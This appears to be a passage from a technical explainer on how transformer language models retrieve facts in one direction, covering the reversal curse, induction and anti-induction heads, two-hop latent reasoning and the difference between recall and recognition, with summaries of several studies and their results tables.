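Attention doesn't require a causal mask, though GPT-type models use one. All six small masked diffusion models in *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) had one dominant head that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the next token. Induction heads in the following layer used these heads to find the answer. In such a model, the position of Daphne Barrington's name could also hold a copy of the film's title.

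### Retrieving to the left and to the right

If attention could use a fact in context equally well in both directions, models should find the token before a given one as easily as the token after it. Veitsman and colleagues tested this with strings of letters and digits. In the string "n s 0 w 6 u p 9 v 8", the token to the right of "u" is "p" and the token to the left is "6". They also had models copy whole strings forward or backward.

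The experiments used two sizes each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning. The strings had 10 to 50 tokens, with 1,500 test strings for each length and random seed. The prompts included worked examples, and the leftward and rightward versions of a retrieval task used the same strings.

Every model was better at retrieving to the right than to the left, and better at copying forward than backward, for every string length and prompt template. The difference remained when the prompts contained examples but no instructions, so it was not simply due to the models processing words such as "left" incorrectly. Larger and instruction-tuned models did better on the leftward tasks, but a clear gap remained.

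The architecture does not seem to cause this difference. Veitsman and colleagues wrote both tasks as short programs in a formal language designed to capture what transformers can learn and then apply to longer inputs. Both programs record which token precedes each position, then which adjacent pairs have occurred. They differ only in the last step, where the program for finding the token to the right of "u" picks one that completes a pair beginning with "u", and the program for finding the token to the left picks one that completes a pair ending with "u". The theory therefore predicts no difference between the directions, and small transformers trained from scratch showed none.

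Fine-tuning also removed the difference. Veitsman and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 separately on each task, using strings of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on strings of 101 to 200 tokens. In runs where training loss reached zero, the model had perfect accuracy in both directions on strings with no repeated tokens.

Researchers removed the connections that make up each kind of lookup to see which heads the models used for copying. Without the induction heads, models could no longer copy strings forward but could still copy them backward. Removing the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. In the fine-tuned models, removing the heads that a task relied on lowered accuracy to zero. The anti-induction heads were weaker than the induction heads in the pretrained models, but fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened them.

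Veitsman and colleagues think pretraining favours induction because induction is the more natural task, though they did not examine the training text. If next-token training causes this preference, the same objective that stores facts in the weights in one direction also makes models better at reading prompts in that direction.

The difference can affect practical work. Given a history of 10 to 25 software changes, Llama models listed them in the original order almost perfectly but made more mistakes when reversing the list. The Qwen models did too poorly on this task for a comparison.

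These results seem to conflict with those of Berglund and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 could reverse a fact almost perfectly when it was in the prompt. But a sentence about a director contains more clues than a string of letters. It states the relation, and the answer to a "who" question should be a person, so the model doesn't have to rely on token order alone. A weakness in leftward retrieval may therefore matter little for a single plain sentence and more for long lists of arbitrary items.

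### Searching a table in reverse

In a harder test, a model must make several lookups in a row. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, modified a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters so that it could run the middle 12 of its 24 layers repeatedly. The prompt contained a scrambled table of rules, such as "Ben passes to Max. Max passes to Eve. Eve passes to Kai." The model had to start at one name and follow the rules for a given number of steps. Shapiro trained it to take one step on each pass through the middle layers, going from Ben to Max, then to Eve, then to Kai.

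The model learned this well in the forward direction. After training on chains of up to eight steps, it solved 84.0% of 1,792 test problems of one to fourteen steps.

Shapiro then trained the model to follow the rule backward, using two kinds of table. One kept the original sentences, so to get from Max to Ben the model had to find "Max" on the right side of a rule and return the name on the left. The other stated the inverse relation, as in "Max receives from Ben", which turned each backward step into a forward lookup.

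With the explicit inverse table, the model solved 63 of 64 problems when it trained on this task alone, and all 64 when training also included forward problems. With the original table and the same amount of training, the model stalled under several training schedules, making some progress on the second and third passes but not learning the later ones. Shapiro concludes that the difficulty lies in the direction of retrieval, not in chaining the steps, since both versions require the same chain.

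Shapiro's result is evidence that a small model already trained on forward chains has trouble learning backward ones, not that transformers can't do a reverse lookup. In a further experiment with inverse tables, the model got 276 of 384 problems right, short of the target of 288, then dropped to 208 with more training. Its performance on forward problems collapsed over the same period, so the new task was interfering with the old one. The GPT-2 model that Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned did learn to retrieve one token to the left perfectly.

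Shapiro notes that these experiments do not bear directly on the reversal curse, because the table is always in the prompt. But they show that stating a fact in context doesn't guarantee that a model can use it equally well in both directions. Rewriting the table helped for much the same reason that adding reversed sentences to the training data helps with facts stored in weights, since in both cases the model no longer has to do the reversal itself.

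### Reading as a learned skill

A transformer's weights give it the ability to use the temporary contents of a prompt. Bietti and colleagues watched this ability develop in small transformers trained on sequences of characters. Most characters followed one another with fixed probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text, but each sequence paired a few "trigger" characters with new, randomly chosen successors. The model could store the fixed probabilities in its weights, but it had to find each trigger's successor in the sequence it was reading.

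A two-layer transformer predicted the successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached only about 55%, as expected if the task requires one head to copy the previous token and another to match it. A simplified version of the two-layer model learned the fixed probabilities before it formed the induction mechanism.

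The induction head learned to respond to any repeated character when the triggers varied during training, but only to the trigger characters when they were fixed. The head's matching matrix can be understood as an associative memory that pairs each token's ordinary vector with its remapped copy. If training has stored pairs for only a few triggers, the head can look up only those. A model needs a more general version of this mechanism to read a fact about an invented director.

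Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a more complex form of reading in three pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts listed short sentences, each followed by a label, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model had to label a new sentence. The model could not have learned what these labels meant during pretraining, so it had to infer their meanings from the examples.

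The models did this in several steps:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty "writer" heads copy the class of each sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, to the label that follows it. The label's position then holds the class as a key and the label itself as a value.
2. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads compare the class of the new sentence with these keys and copy the labels that match.
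3. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

(These head counts come mainly from Qwen3-4B. The other two models follow the same general procedure but divide the work differently among their heads.)

To test the first step, Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and copied internal activity from one to the other. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt changed Qwen's answer, and transferring only the values at the label positions in nine upper layers reproduced 86% of that effect. When they replaced an example sentence with one of the other class, most of the effect came through the keys. The label position therefore holds both the label and the class, but the label affects the answer mainly through the values and the class mainly through the keys.

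No single reader head was essential, but removing twenty of them lowered the correct label's score relative to the wrong one's by 0.74 nats, which roughly halves the odds in its favour. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

The label holds a copy of information about the sentence before it, just as the film does about Daphne Barrington in the earlier example. But Gao and Gao tested only the forward direction, from a sentence to its label. To go from "foo" to the kind of sentence it labels, the model would need heads that match the label and return the class. Most of the tests also covered only two classes at a time, with up to twelve examples, so the experiments don't establish that models read ordinary statements of fact this way.

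Training also affects whether a model reads from the prompt at all. The models Gao and Gao studied gave the right label only about 20% of the time with one example per class, compared with 96% with six examples per class. Gao and Gao traced part of this difference to a signal that detects repeated labels and makes the readers attend to them. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the start of the prompt, which contains nothing useful for the task. In small transformers trained from scratch, this signal appeared only when labels that occurred just once were unreliable during training. A 1-billion-parameter model from another family, OLMo-2, never developed the readers' ability to match classes and never learned the task.

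Retrieval from the prompt can also depend on a particular layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. The prompts contained a dictionary of eight entries and a question such as "What is the value of mango?" Each of the four models answered at least 99% of these questions correctly. This ability appeared abruptly when the researchers kept one specific ordinary attention layer, whereas knowledge stored in the weights increased gradually with depth. This suggests that the two kinds of recall rely on different parts of the network.

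### Directional weights and two-way attention

One explanation for the gap is that weights store facts in one direction while attention works in both. This is right at least about how much the model has to learn. An attention head that can go from a film to an earlier name works for any film and any name, including ones invented after training, whereas an entry in an MLP layer serves only one fact.

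It also helps explain why reading a sentence during training isn't enough. While the model processes the sentence, the vector at the film's position can hold information about both entities, just as it can in a prompt. But next-token training doesn't require the weight update to preserve the link back to Daphne Barrington, and the vector is gone after the model processes the sentence.

A model can use a fact in the prompt in either direction, but individual attention heads do not work both ways. A head that finds what came after a token does not automatically find what came before it, so each direction needs its own heads, and pretraining seems to make the forward ones stronger. Having the information in context is also not always an advantage. Transformers fail one path-finding task when the map is in the prompt but solve it once training has stored the map in their weights.

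If this account is correct, removing the anti-induction heads should make it harder for a model to name the director from the film, even with the sentence in its prompt, but should not affect its ability to name the film from the director. Veitsman and colleagues found this pattern when models copied strings of letters. The same experiment with sentences about people and films would show whether models reverse facts with these heads or with more flexible ones that can retrieve an entity from anywhere in the prompt.

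## Combining two stored facts without writing out the steps

Suppose a model learns from one document that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and from another who composed the film's music. Answering "Who wrote the music for the film that Daphne Barrington directed?" requires both facts, but the question doesn't name the film that connects them. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the film its bridge entity. A model that reasons in writing can first produce the title and then look up the composer with the title in its context, but one that has to answer immediately must make both lookups in a single forward pass.

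### What a lookup store predicts

Let d, f and c be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for the director, the film and the composer. As in the matrix M, the entry fdᵀ turns the director into the film, and cfᵀ turns the film into the composer. Two MLP layers each hold one entry and add their output to a residual stream that starts as d. (This leaves out the relations.) If the first layer holds the fact about the director, the stream develops like this:

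- after layer 1: d + f(dᵀd) = d + f
- after layer 2: d + f + cfᵀ(d + f) = d + f + c

If the layers hold the facts in the opposite order, the result is different:

- after layer 1: d + c(fᵀd) = d
- after layer 2: d + f(dᵀd) = d + f

Suppose a model must use one stored fact to identify a film and another to name its composer. If it doesn't write out the steps, it needs the second fact in a later layer than the first. If the second fact is in the same layer or an earlier one, the model finds the film but not the composer, even though both facts are in its weights, because each layer runs only once. A fact that comes first in some questions and second in others therefore needs two copies.

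The first lookup must also return the film's vector in the form that the second entry uses as its key. If the first lookup returns the film's output vector, f_out, but the second entry's key is the film's input vector, f_in, the second lookup gives c(f_inᵀf_out). As with the transposed entry in the reverse query, this is close to zero when the two vectors are unrelated, even if the layers are in the right order.

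### One question followed through the layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for these two lookups in six open models, using 82,020 two-hop queries built from Wikidata. In one query, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded queries that a model could answer from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", since the model might be guessing a famous name or relying on a direct association. Among the remaining queries, they compared those the model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it had both facts stored.

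To find out which entity a vector represented, they inserted it into another prompt, which gave short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and let the model continue with a description of the inserted entity. They also blocked attention between positions to see when information moved. These are the average layers at which each stage first appeared in the 32-layer version of Meta's Llama 2, with the "Imagine" query as the example:

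| Stage | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "John Lennon" is readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Information from "Imagine" reaches the last position | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| "John Lennon" is readable at the last position | 15.3 | 16.4 |
| "Yoko Ono" is readable at the last position | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| An MLP layer's output favours the word the model then produces | 25.2 | 26.0 |

For correct answers, the stages follow the order that a lookup store requires. For wrong answers, information tends to leave "Imagine" before the bridge entity is readable there. But each average covers only the queries where the method detected that stage, so the table doesn't show the path of any single query from start to finish. For example, the method detected the first stage for 56% of the correct answers.

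Biran and colleagues suggest that the first lookup often finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. The timing only partly supports this. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later for wrong answers than for correct ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

Back-patching tests the idea more directly. It takes a vector recorded at one layer, puts it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and lets the model continue from there, which gives the model more layers to finish the computation. Depending on the model and the position, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. These figures are upper limits, because a query counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. Some corrections may have come from disturbing the model in a lucky way.

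Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced a two-hop answer inside a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. According to Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the trace also revealed shortcut circuits alongside the two-step route. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the same question in Google's Gemma-2 2B, which also answers "Austin". Traces of single prompts can show that a model sometimes combines facts internally, but not how often. Dallas, Texas and Austin also appear together in a lot of text, which makes a shortcut easy to learn.

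### Why a second copy may be missing

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training an 8-layer transformer from scratch on random facts. Each of 2,000 entities had 20 relations to other entities. The training data contained all of these facts and many two-hop conclusions drawn from 95% of them. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

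The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, it answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly, even when the facts involved had been used in other training conclusions. It approached perfect accuracy on questions about those facts only after training for about fifty times as long, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Grokking came sooner when the training data had more conclusions per fact, but not when there was more data with the same ratio of conclusions to facts. Accuracy on questions about the held-out 5% of facts stayed at zero even after two million steps.

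To see why, Wang and colleagues swapped internal vectors between prompts and decoded others with the output matrix. The lower layers looked up the bridge entity by layer 5, and the upper layers used it to look up the answer. For the held-out facts, the model also retrieved the bridge entity by layer 5, but the second lookup failed. Training had never used these facts as a second step, so nothing had pushed the model to store a copy of them in the upper layers. A variant that shared parameters between layers did better on held-out facts, as this explanation predicts.

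The same kind of model succeeded at comparing two entities, for example by age, even when training had never used their ages in a comparison. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers retrieve both ages in parallel, at the positions of the two entities, and the upper layers compare them. The model needs to store only one copy of each fact. Needing two facts at once therefore can't by itself explain two-hop failures.

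In a harder version of the comparison task, facts in weights worked better than facts in the prompt. The model had to search thousands of facts to find two unnamed entities that connected the two in the question. The small transformer, after long training on those facts, scored 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, scored between 11.3% and 37.3% with the facts in the prompt, where guessing would score 33.3%. The test favours the small transformer because it was trained on this task, but it shows that the prompt's advantage can reverse when a question requires a large search.

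### Facts learned apart and facts learned together

Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested two-hop questions in full-sized models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They invented 693 chains in which one person is married to another, who was born in some city. Each fact appeared in the training data in thirty wordings. For 450 chains, the data also included a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine the facts. They kept the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains as a test.

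| How the model received the two facts | Two-hop accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above zero |
| In the prompt, among ten unrelated chains | Above zero |
| First fact from fine-tuning, second from pretraining | About 20% |

After learning the facts separately, the models could answer each single question and did well on two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, two open models gave the correct city no more probability than a random city from the test set. The researchers could measure this probability only for those two models.

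When a model combines two facts from the same training document, it may not be looking up each one. If Russ, his wife and her birthplace appear in one text, training can link Russ directly to the city. A model can't use that shortcut for facts it sees for the first time in the prompt, but it can attend to both statements. Even so, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. They also trained a three-layer transformer on such prompts, and it guessed for a long time before abruptly reaching 100% accuracy.

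Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because the second fact was stored in an earlier layer than the first. If training had spread facts evenly over the layers, about half the chains would have the first fact in the earlier layer by luck, and a model limited only by order should answer about half the questions. The models answered almost none beyond chance. The researchers then trained Llama 3 on the first facts using only layers 0 to 12 and on the second facts using only layers 12 to 24. This lowered the test loss slightly but left it close to chance.

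That is evidence that order is not the whole explanation. But a third stage trained all layers on two-hop questions and could have moved some facts, and training in stages made the models worse at recalling single facts. The researchers also trained a vector in layer 10 to represent the bridge entity, which worked for the training questions but not for new ones.

They suggest that the bridge entity has the wrong form for the second lookup. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, and training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. Neither sentence makes the output work as a key for the second lookup. This is the problem of f_out and f_in. Writing out the steps removes it because the model then reads "Hay" as an ordinary input token.

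The 20% result comes from seventeen sets of facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". The test questions were about the language, such as who created it. Since Llama 3 could answer only about 65% of the direct questions about languages and other real entities, it combined the facts in perhaps a third of the cases where it knew both. Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and left the explanation open. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the upper layers may already hold a copy of the facts about Scala, because pretraining text uses them in many contexts, including as the second step of longer inferences. Scala has also appeared often enough for the model to learn to connect its output and input forms.

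Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Extractive Structures*, had introduced the test that pairs a fine-tuned fact with one from pretraining, along with a theoretical framework for the circuits that let a model draw implications from a new fact. Their results covered a single type of entity, such as cities linked to people, so Balesni and colleagues tried seventeen sets. Some facts learned in pretraining support new inferences better than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates active facts, which help a model extend what it learns in fine-tuning to new cases, from inert facts, which it can only recall. How easily a linear readout could recover a fact before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether it was active than the model's ability to recall it. How a model stores older knowledge therefore seems to affect which inferences it can draw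 from new facts.

### Moving memorised facts to another layer

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, applied a form of back-patching to facts that models had just learned through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on biomedical and academic facts that the models had mostly not known. The models then recalled at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of two-hop questions that combined them, such as "Which drug targets the gene expressed in the embryo?"

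The researchers copied the vector of the first entity in the question from one layer to another, earlier or later, without adding any new information. With the best pair of layers for each question, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. As a control, they inserted the vector from an unrelated question. For biomedical facts, the results were these:

| Model | No change | Unrelated vector | Two preset moves | Best move per question |
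|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 7.8% | 15.0% | 34.9% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 11.4% | 18.4% | 43.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.4% | 19.4% | 40.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 12.6% | 20.7% | 32.1% | 40.4% |

The gain from unrelated vectors confirms that some repairs happen by chance. It probably understates how many, because the control used one insertion per layer, while the search for the best move covered every pair of layers. The first version of the study avoids this problem with two moves that Dai and colleagues fixed in advance for each model, one from a late layer to the middle and one from an early layer to the middle. These two moves produced much larger gains than the control, despite far fewer attempts.

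The useful vectors came from both early and late layers. A late vector may help because it contains the result of a lookup that finished too late, as Biran and colleagues proposed, but this can't explain why an early vector helps. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores the fact in early and late layers and doesn't bring it into the middle layers, where the second step takes place. They also trained models on one question's facts at a time and repeated the scan during training. Among the runs that eventually answered the two-hop question, at least one move already produced the full answer in 63% to 73% of cases when the model first memorised the facts, compared with only 5% to 12% without a move. In unsuccessful runs, the useful vectors spread to more layers and then stopped spreading. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which becomes too small to change the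 weights much once the model recalls the single facts.

They then added a loss term to the training that used only single facts and pulled the entity's vector in a middle layer toward its vector in a later layer. Two-hop accuracy roughly doubled in the two Qwen models they tried, from 9.6% to 18.7% in the larger one, and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models. Applying the same term to the words just before the entity had no effect. The improvement doesn't depend on searching for a move that happens to work, although the models still got most questions wrong.

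On the questions that these methods fix, the model had stored the facts, but at the wrong depth to reuse them. The effects of depth and form are hard to separate, because moving a vector changes both which layers process it and what kind of vector they receive. That could explain why moving vectors worked when Balesni and colleagues gained almost nothing by placing the facts in the right order. In all of these questions, the model used each fact in the direction it had learned. Moving a vector helps only if some layer has already retrieved something useful, so it would not help if no layer retrieved Daphne Barrington's name when the model read the film's title.

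## Whether the reverse fact is missing or only out of reach

When a model fails to name the director of "A Journey Through Time", it may have no link from the film to Daphne Barrington, or it may have a link that the question doesn't activate. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Comparing three abilities can help to tell them apart:

- Recall: given the film, the model produces "Daphne Barrington".
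- Recognition: given the film and several names, it picks hers.
- Search: given only the film, it lists directors it knows of, recalls what each one made, and stops at the match.

To recall the name in a single step, a model needs something in its weights that leads from the film to the name. Recognition and search don't require this, because the name is already in the input when the model compares it with the film.

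### Why checking a pair needs no reverse entry

The lookup matrix M = e₃e₁ᵀ + e₄e₂ᵀ turns Daphne Barrington (e₁) into her film (e₃) and a second director (e₂) into his (e₄), but returns zero for either film. To check a candidate, the model looks up the candidate's film and compares it with the film in the question:

e₃ᵀ(Me₁) = e₃ᵀe₃ = 1, e₃ᵀ(Me₂) = e₃ᵀe₄ = 0.

Daphne Barrington fits and the second director doesn't. Repeating this check for all four vectors gives 1, 0, 0, 0, which are the entries of Mᵀe₃. A search therefore recovers the reverse answer that the forward pass can't compute in one step, but it takes one lookup per candidate and fails if the right name is not on the list.

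Success at recognition or search shows that the weights link the two entities in at least one direction, but it isn't evidence that they also store the reverse fact.

### Recognizing the director from a list

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, compared recall with recognition on the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then asked them open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the lowest and highest score among the six models. Scores on open questions measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the response. Guessing on multiple choice would score 25%.

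| Question | Facts stated name first | Facts stated description first |
|---|---|---|
| Open, name given | 91.5–97.4% | 4.9–11.1% |
| Open, description given | 0.3–3.9% | 84.6–94.2% |
| Multiple choice, name given | 65.3–74.7% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Multiple choice, description given | 64.8–78.3% | 22.3–31.4% |

The models showed the reversal curse on open-ended questions, but on multiple-choice questions they could match a description to a name if the name had come first in training. One model, a version of Llama 2, had learned that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". When asked who directed it, the model answered "Cora Bellingham". When a multiple-choice question offered both names and two others, the model chose Daphne Barrington.

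It would explain this if the models start from the names in the options and look up the description that goes with each. Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. On questions that gave a description and offered names, the recalled fact began with a name 82% to 97% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the same models also started from names on questions about real celebrities. A measure that combines attention weights with gradients also showed that names influenced the answer more than descriptions did in the middle and later layers.

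The names have to be in the prompt for this to work, because a name the model hasn't yet produced can't trigger a forward lookup. This may be why the options didn't help Gemini when Lampinen and colleagues scored them only as continuations of the description.

The right-hand column is harder to explain. After training on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne", the models could name the composer when asked directly. When the same question came with four names to choose from, they did little better than guessing, although the question still included the description from which they had recalled the name. Lin and colleagues think the models start from the names even when, as here, they can't recall the fact from a name. In one example, the model wrote that a different person on the list had composed the piece, and chose him. Of the four models that wrote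 down a fact before answering, three did improve on these questions, to between 42% and 48%.

The fact about Uriah Hawthorne was certainly in the weights, so failing one kind of test doesn't show that a fact is absent. The result also counts against the idea that the models choose whichever name and description appeared together most often, because names and descriptions appeared together just as often in the description-first facts.

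Changes to training did not remove the habit. Twenty passes through the data instead of three made no difference, and training on multiple-choice questions about other celebrities helped only with those celebrities. A fill-in-the-blank objective raised accuracy on open-ended reverse questions about name-first facts to about 90%, but recognition of description-first facts stayed close to chance. Lin and colleagues suspect that pretraining text causes the habit. A language model classified the name as the grammatical subject in 76.9% of a sample of Wikipedia sentences containing a person's name. They didn't train a model from scratch to test whether such text is the cause.

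### Verifying a child that the model cannot name

Forward checking also works on real facts, where open recall almost always fails. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on parents and children from Wikidata, a public database. They chose children who have English Wikipedia articles. Each model completed the prompt "[parent]'s child is" for 512 parents, and between 0.4% and 1.2% of the completions named a true child.

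They then gave the models candidates. The forward score of a candidate is the probability of the parent's name after "[child]'s parent is". The reverse score is the probability of the child's name after "[parent]'s child is", corrected for how probable that name is without a parent. The table shows how often the highest average score across the four models belonged to a true child:

| Candidates | Forward score | Corrected reverse score |
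|---|---|---|
| The child and 63 random names | 87.9% | 73.4% |
| The child and 63 names, half of them similar to the parent's | 71.3% | 55.9% |
| Names the models picked from a list of 8,218 | 66.2% | 39.1% |

By Bayes' rule,

P(child | parent) / P(child) = P(parent | child) / P(parent).

The left side is the corrected reverse score, and the right side is the forward score divided by a number that is the same for every candidate. A model with consistent probabilities would therefore rank the candidates identically in both columns. The correction is only an estimate, but even after Seo and Lim tuned it, the forward score still led by at least 10 points. The forward link thus contains information that the models don't fully use when they predict in reverse.

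The reverse scores are still far above the 1.6% expected from picking one of 64 names at random. Surnames explain part of this, because a rule that picks a candidate with the parent's surname is right 56% of the time on the random lists. But when parent and child have different surnames, accuracy is still 44.3% with the corrected reverse score and 73.3% with the forward score. Unlike GPT-3 with the invented celebrities, these models seem to have some link from parent to child, although other cues, such as names from the same language, may have helped.

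Producing a name is also hard in the forward direction. Seo and Lim collected 36 completions of "[child]'s parent is" for every candidate on the random lists. For 83% of the parents, no completion for any candidate gave the parent's name, yet the forward score picked a true child for 88%. Some failures to name a child may therefore come from a general difficulty producing rare names.

The better direction also depends on who is famous. Seo and Lim collected another 1,024 facts in which the parent was well known and the child had no English Wikipedia article. For these facts, the sentence that began with the parent worked better, whether the question asked for the parent or the child. They suggest this is because text about a well-known person usually makes that person the subject. The two sets of facts also differ in the periods and kinds of names they cover, so fame may not be the only cause.

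Forward checking can supply the missing training data. Seo and Lim had the four models choose a child for each parent by forward score, then trained a small diffusion model to complete "[parent]'s child is" with the chosen name. They excluded sentences about these children's parents from the training data. When the choices came from the random lists, the small model named a true child for 85.3% of the parents it had trained on, compared with 71.9% when they came from corrected reverse scores. Control models that never trained on reverse answers stayed below 3%. The small model also reproduced the wrong choices.

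### Searching without a list

A model that reasons in writing can generate the candidates itself, and Chaudhry and colleagues trained theirs on reasoning examples that encouraged this. The model still often failed on its first attempt because its checks were unreliable, but it succeeded more often when it could try several times.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) looks at reasoning in larger models and separates facts a model has encoded from facts it hasn't. In models trained to reason at length, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the model couldn't give directly, but at most 20% of the unencoded ones. Reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. This suggests that many reverse failures in large models are failures of access in a broad sense. But if the model reaches the answer by checking candidates in the forward direction,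 the gain doesn't show whether a reverse link exists.

### Learning a fact and learning how to retrieve it

The clearest case of a stored fact that a question fails to retrieve involves no reversal. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained models on invented capitals and always tested them in the forward direction. They gave the country and asked for the capital, changing only the wording of the request.

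They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, in two stages:

1. Both copies learned 1,000 capitals. One saw only statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw each fact in five forms, including "Capital of A: B." and a question with its answer.
2. Both then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

These are the results on 300 of the new facts, averaged over eight training runs:

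| Prompt | Statements only in stage 1 | Five forms in stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Only the first of these prompts appeared in either stage. The second stage was identical for the copies, so the difference must come from what they learned before they saw the new countries. The statement-only copy still scored 0.0% on the list form, "- Capital of X:", after training four times as long on the new statements.

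Accuracy on the list form rose to 63.9% even when the first stage paired each country with another country's capital, and to 90.0% when it used currencies instead of capitals. The models had learned a way of responding to a kind of request, which carried over to new facts but much less to wordings that shared little with the forms in training (last two rows).

Retrieval depended mostly on the last few words of the prompt. Ending the list form with "is" instead of a colon raised the statement-only copy's accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Jang and colleagues therefore tested the context state, the hidden vector at the last position before the answer. When they replaced the list form's context state with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on the statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%.

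The inserted vector didn't supply the answer. At layer 4 of 24, context states from questions about a different country (95.1%) and about a currency (94.6%) worked almost as well. A random vector of the same length had no effect, and neither did replacing the vector at the country's name. Most of the difference lay along a single direction, which the researchers computed by comparing prompts that end in "is" with prompts that end in a colon. Adding this direction to the list form's context state gave 92.1%.

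This fits the three steps of recall. The country's vector would lead to the capital however the prompt is worded, and the context state would determine whether the later layers extract it.

In the second stage, Jang and colleagues also trained the statement-only copy on the same sentences as before while shifting its context state toward those of other request forms. They then removed the shift and tested the copy on "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to compute the shift. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training without a shift and 10.0% after training with a random one. Training seems to tie a fact to the model's state when it learns the fact, and not only to the country's name.

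The effect is weaker in some larger models. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 60.3% on the list form after seeing only statements. Jang and colleagues caution that their experiments use controlled sentences, and that the context state doesn't explain every failure to retrieve a fact.

### Whether the same explanation covers reversal

If the reverse query were just another request form, a model that had practised reversing some facts should be able to reverse others. Jang and colleagues found this kind of transfer. When just 5% of the new facts appeared in the other request forms, accuracy on the list form rose from 0.0% to 38.1% for facts that had appeared only as statements.

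Practice at reversing some facts has transferred poorly to others in comparable experiments. After training on some facts in both orders, neither GPT-3 nor the GPT-2-type model that Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained could reverse the facts given in only one order. This is some of the best evidence that the reverse link is absent, but it isn't conclusive. The models that Lin and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions also failed to transfer their practice, even though they had the facts.

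The two failures also differ in what the prompt contains. Every prompt in the capitals experiment includes the country, which is the key to the stored fact, whereas a reverse query includes only the film. A better context state might make the later layers try to retrieve a director's name, but they could retrieve the right one only if the film's vector led to it.

Jang and colleagues didn't test reverse queries, but their method could be applied to them. A researcher could train a model on some films in both orders and on Daphne Barrington's film in only one. They could then take the context state from a successful reverse query and insert it into the failing query about her film. If the model then produced her name, the reverse fact would have been stored but out of reach. If it produced another director's name, the reverse link would more likely be missing.

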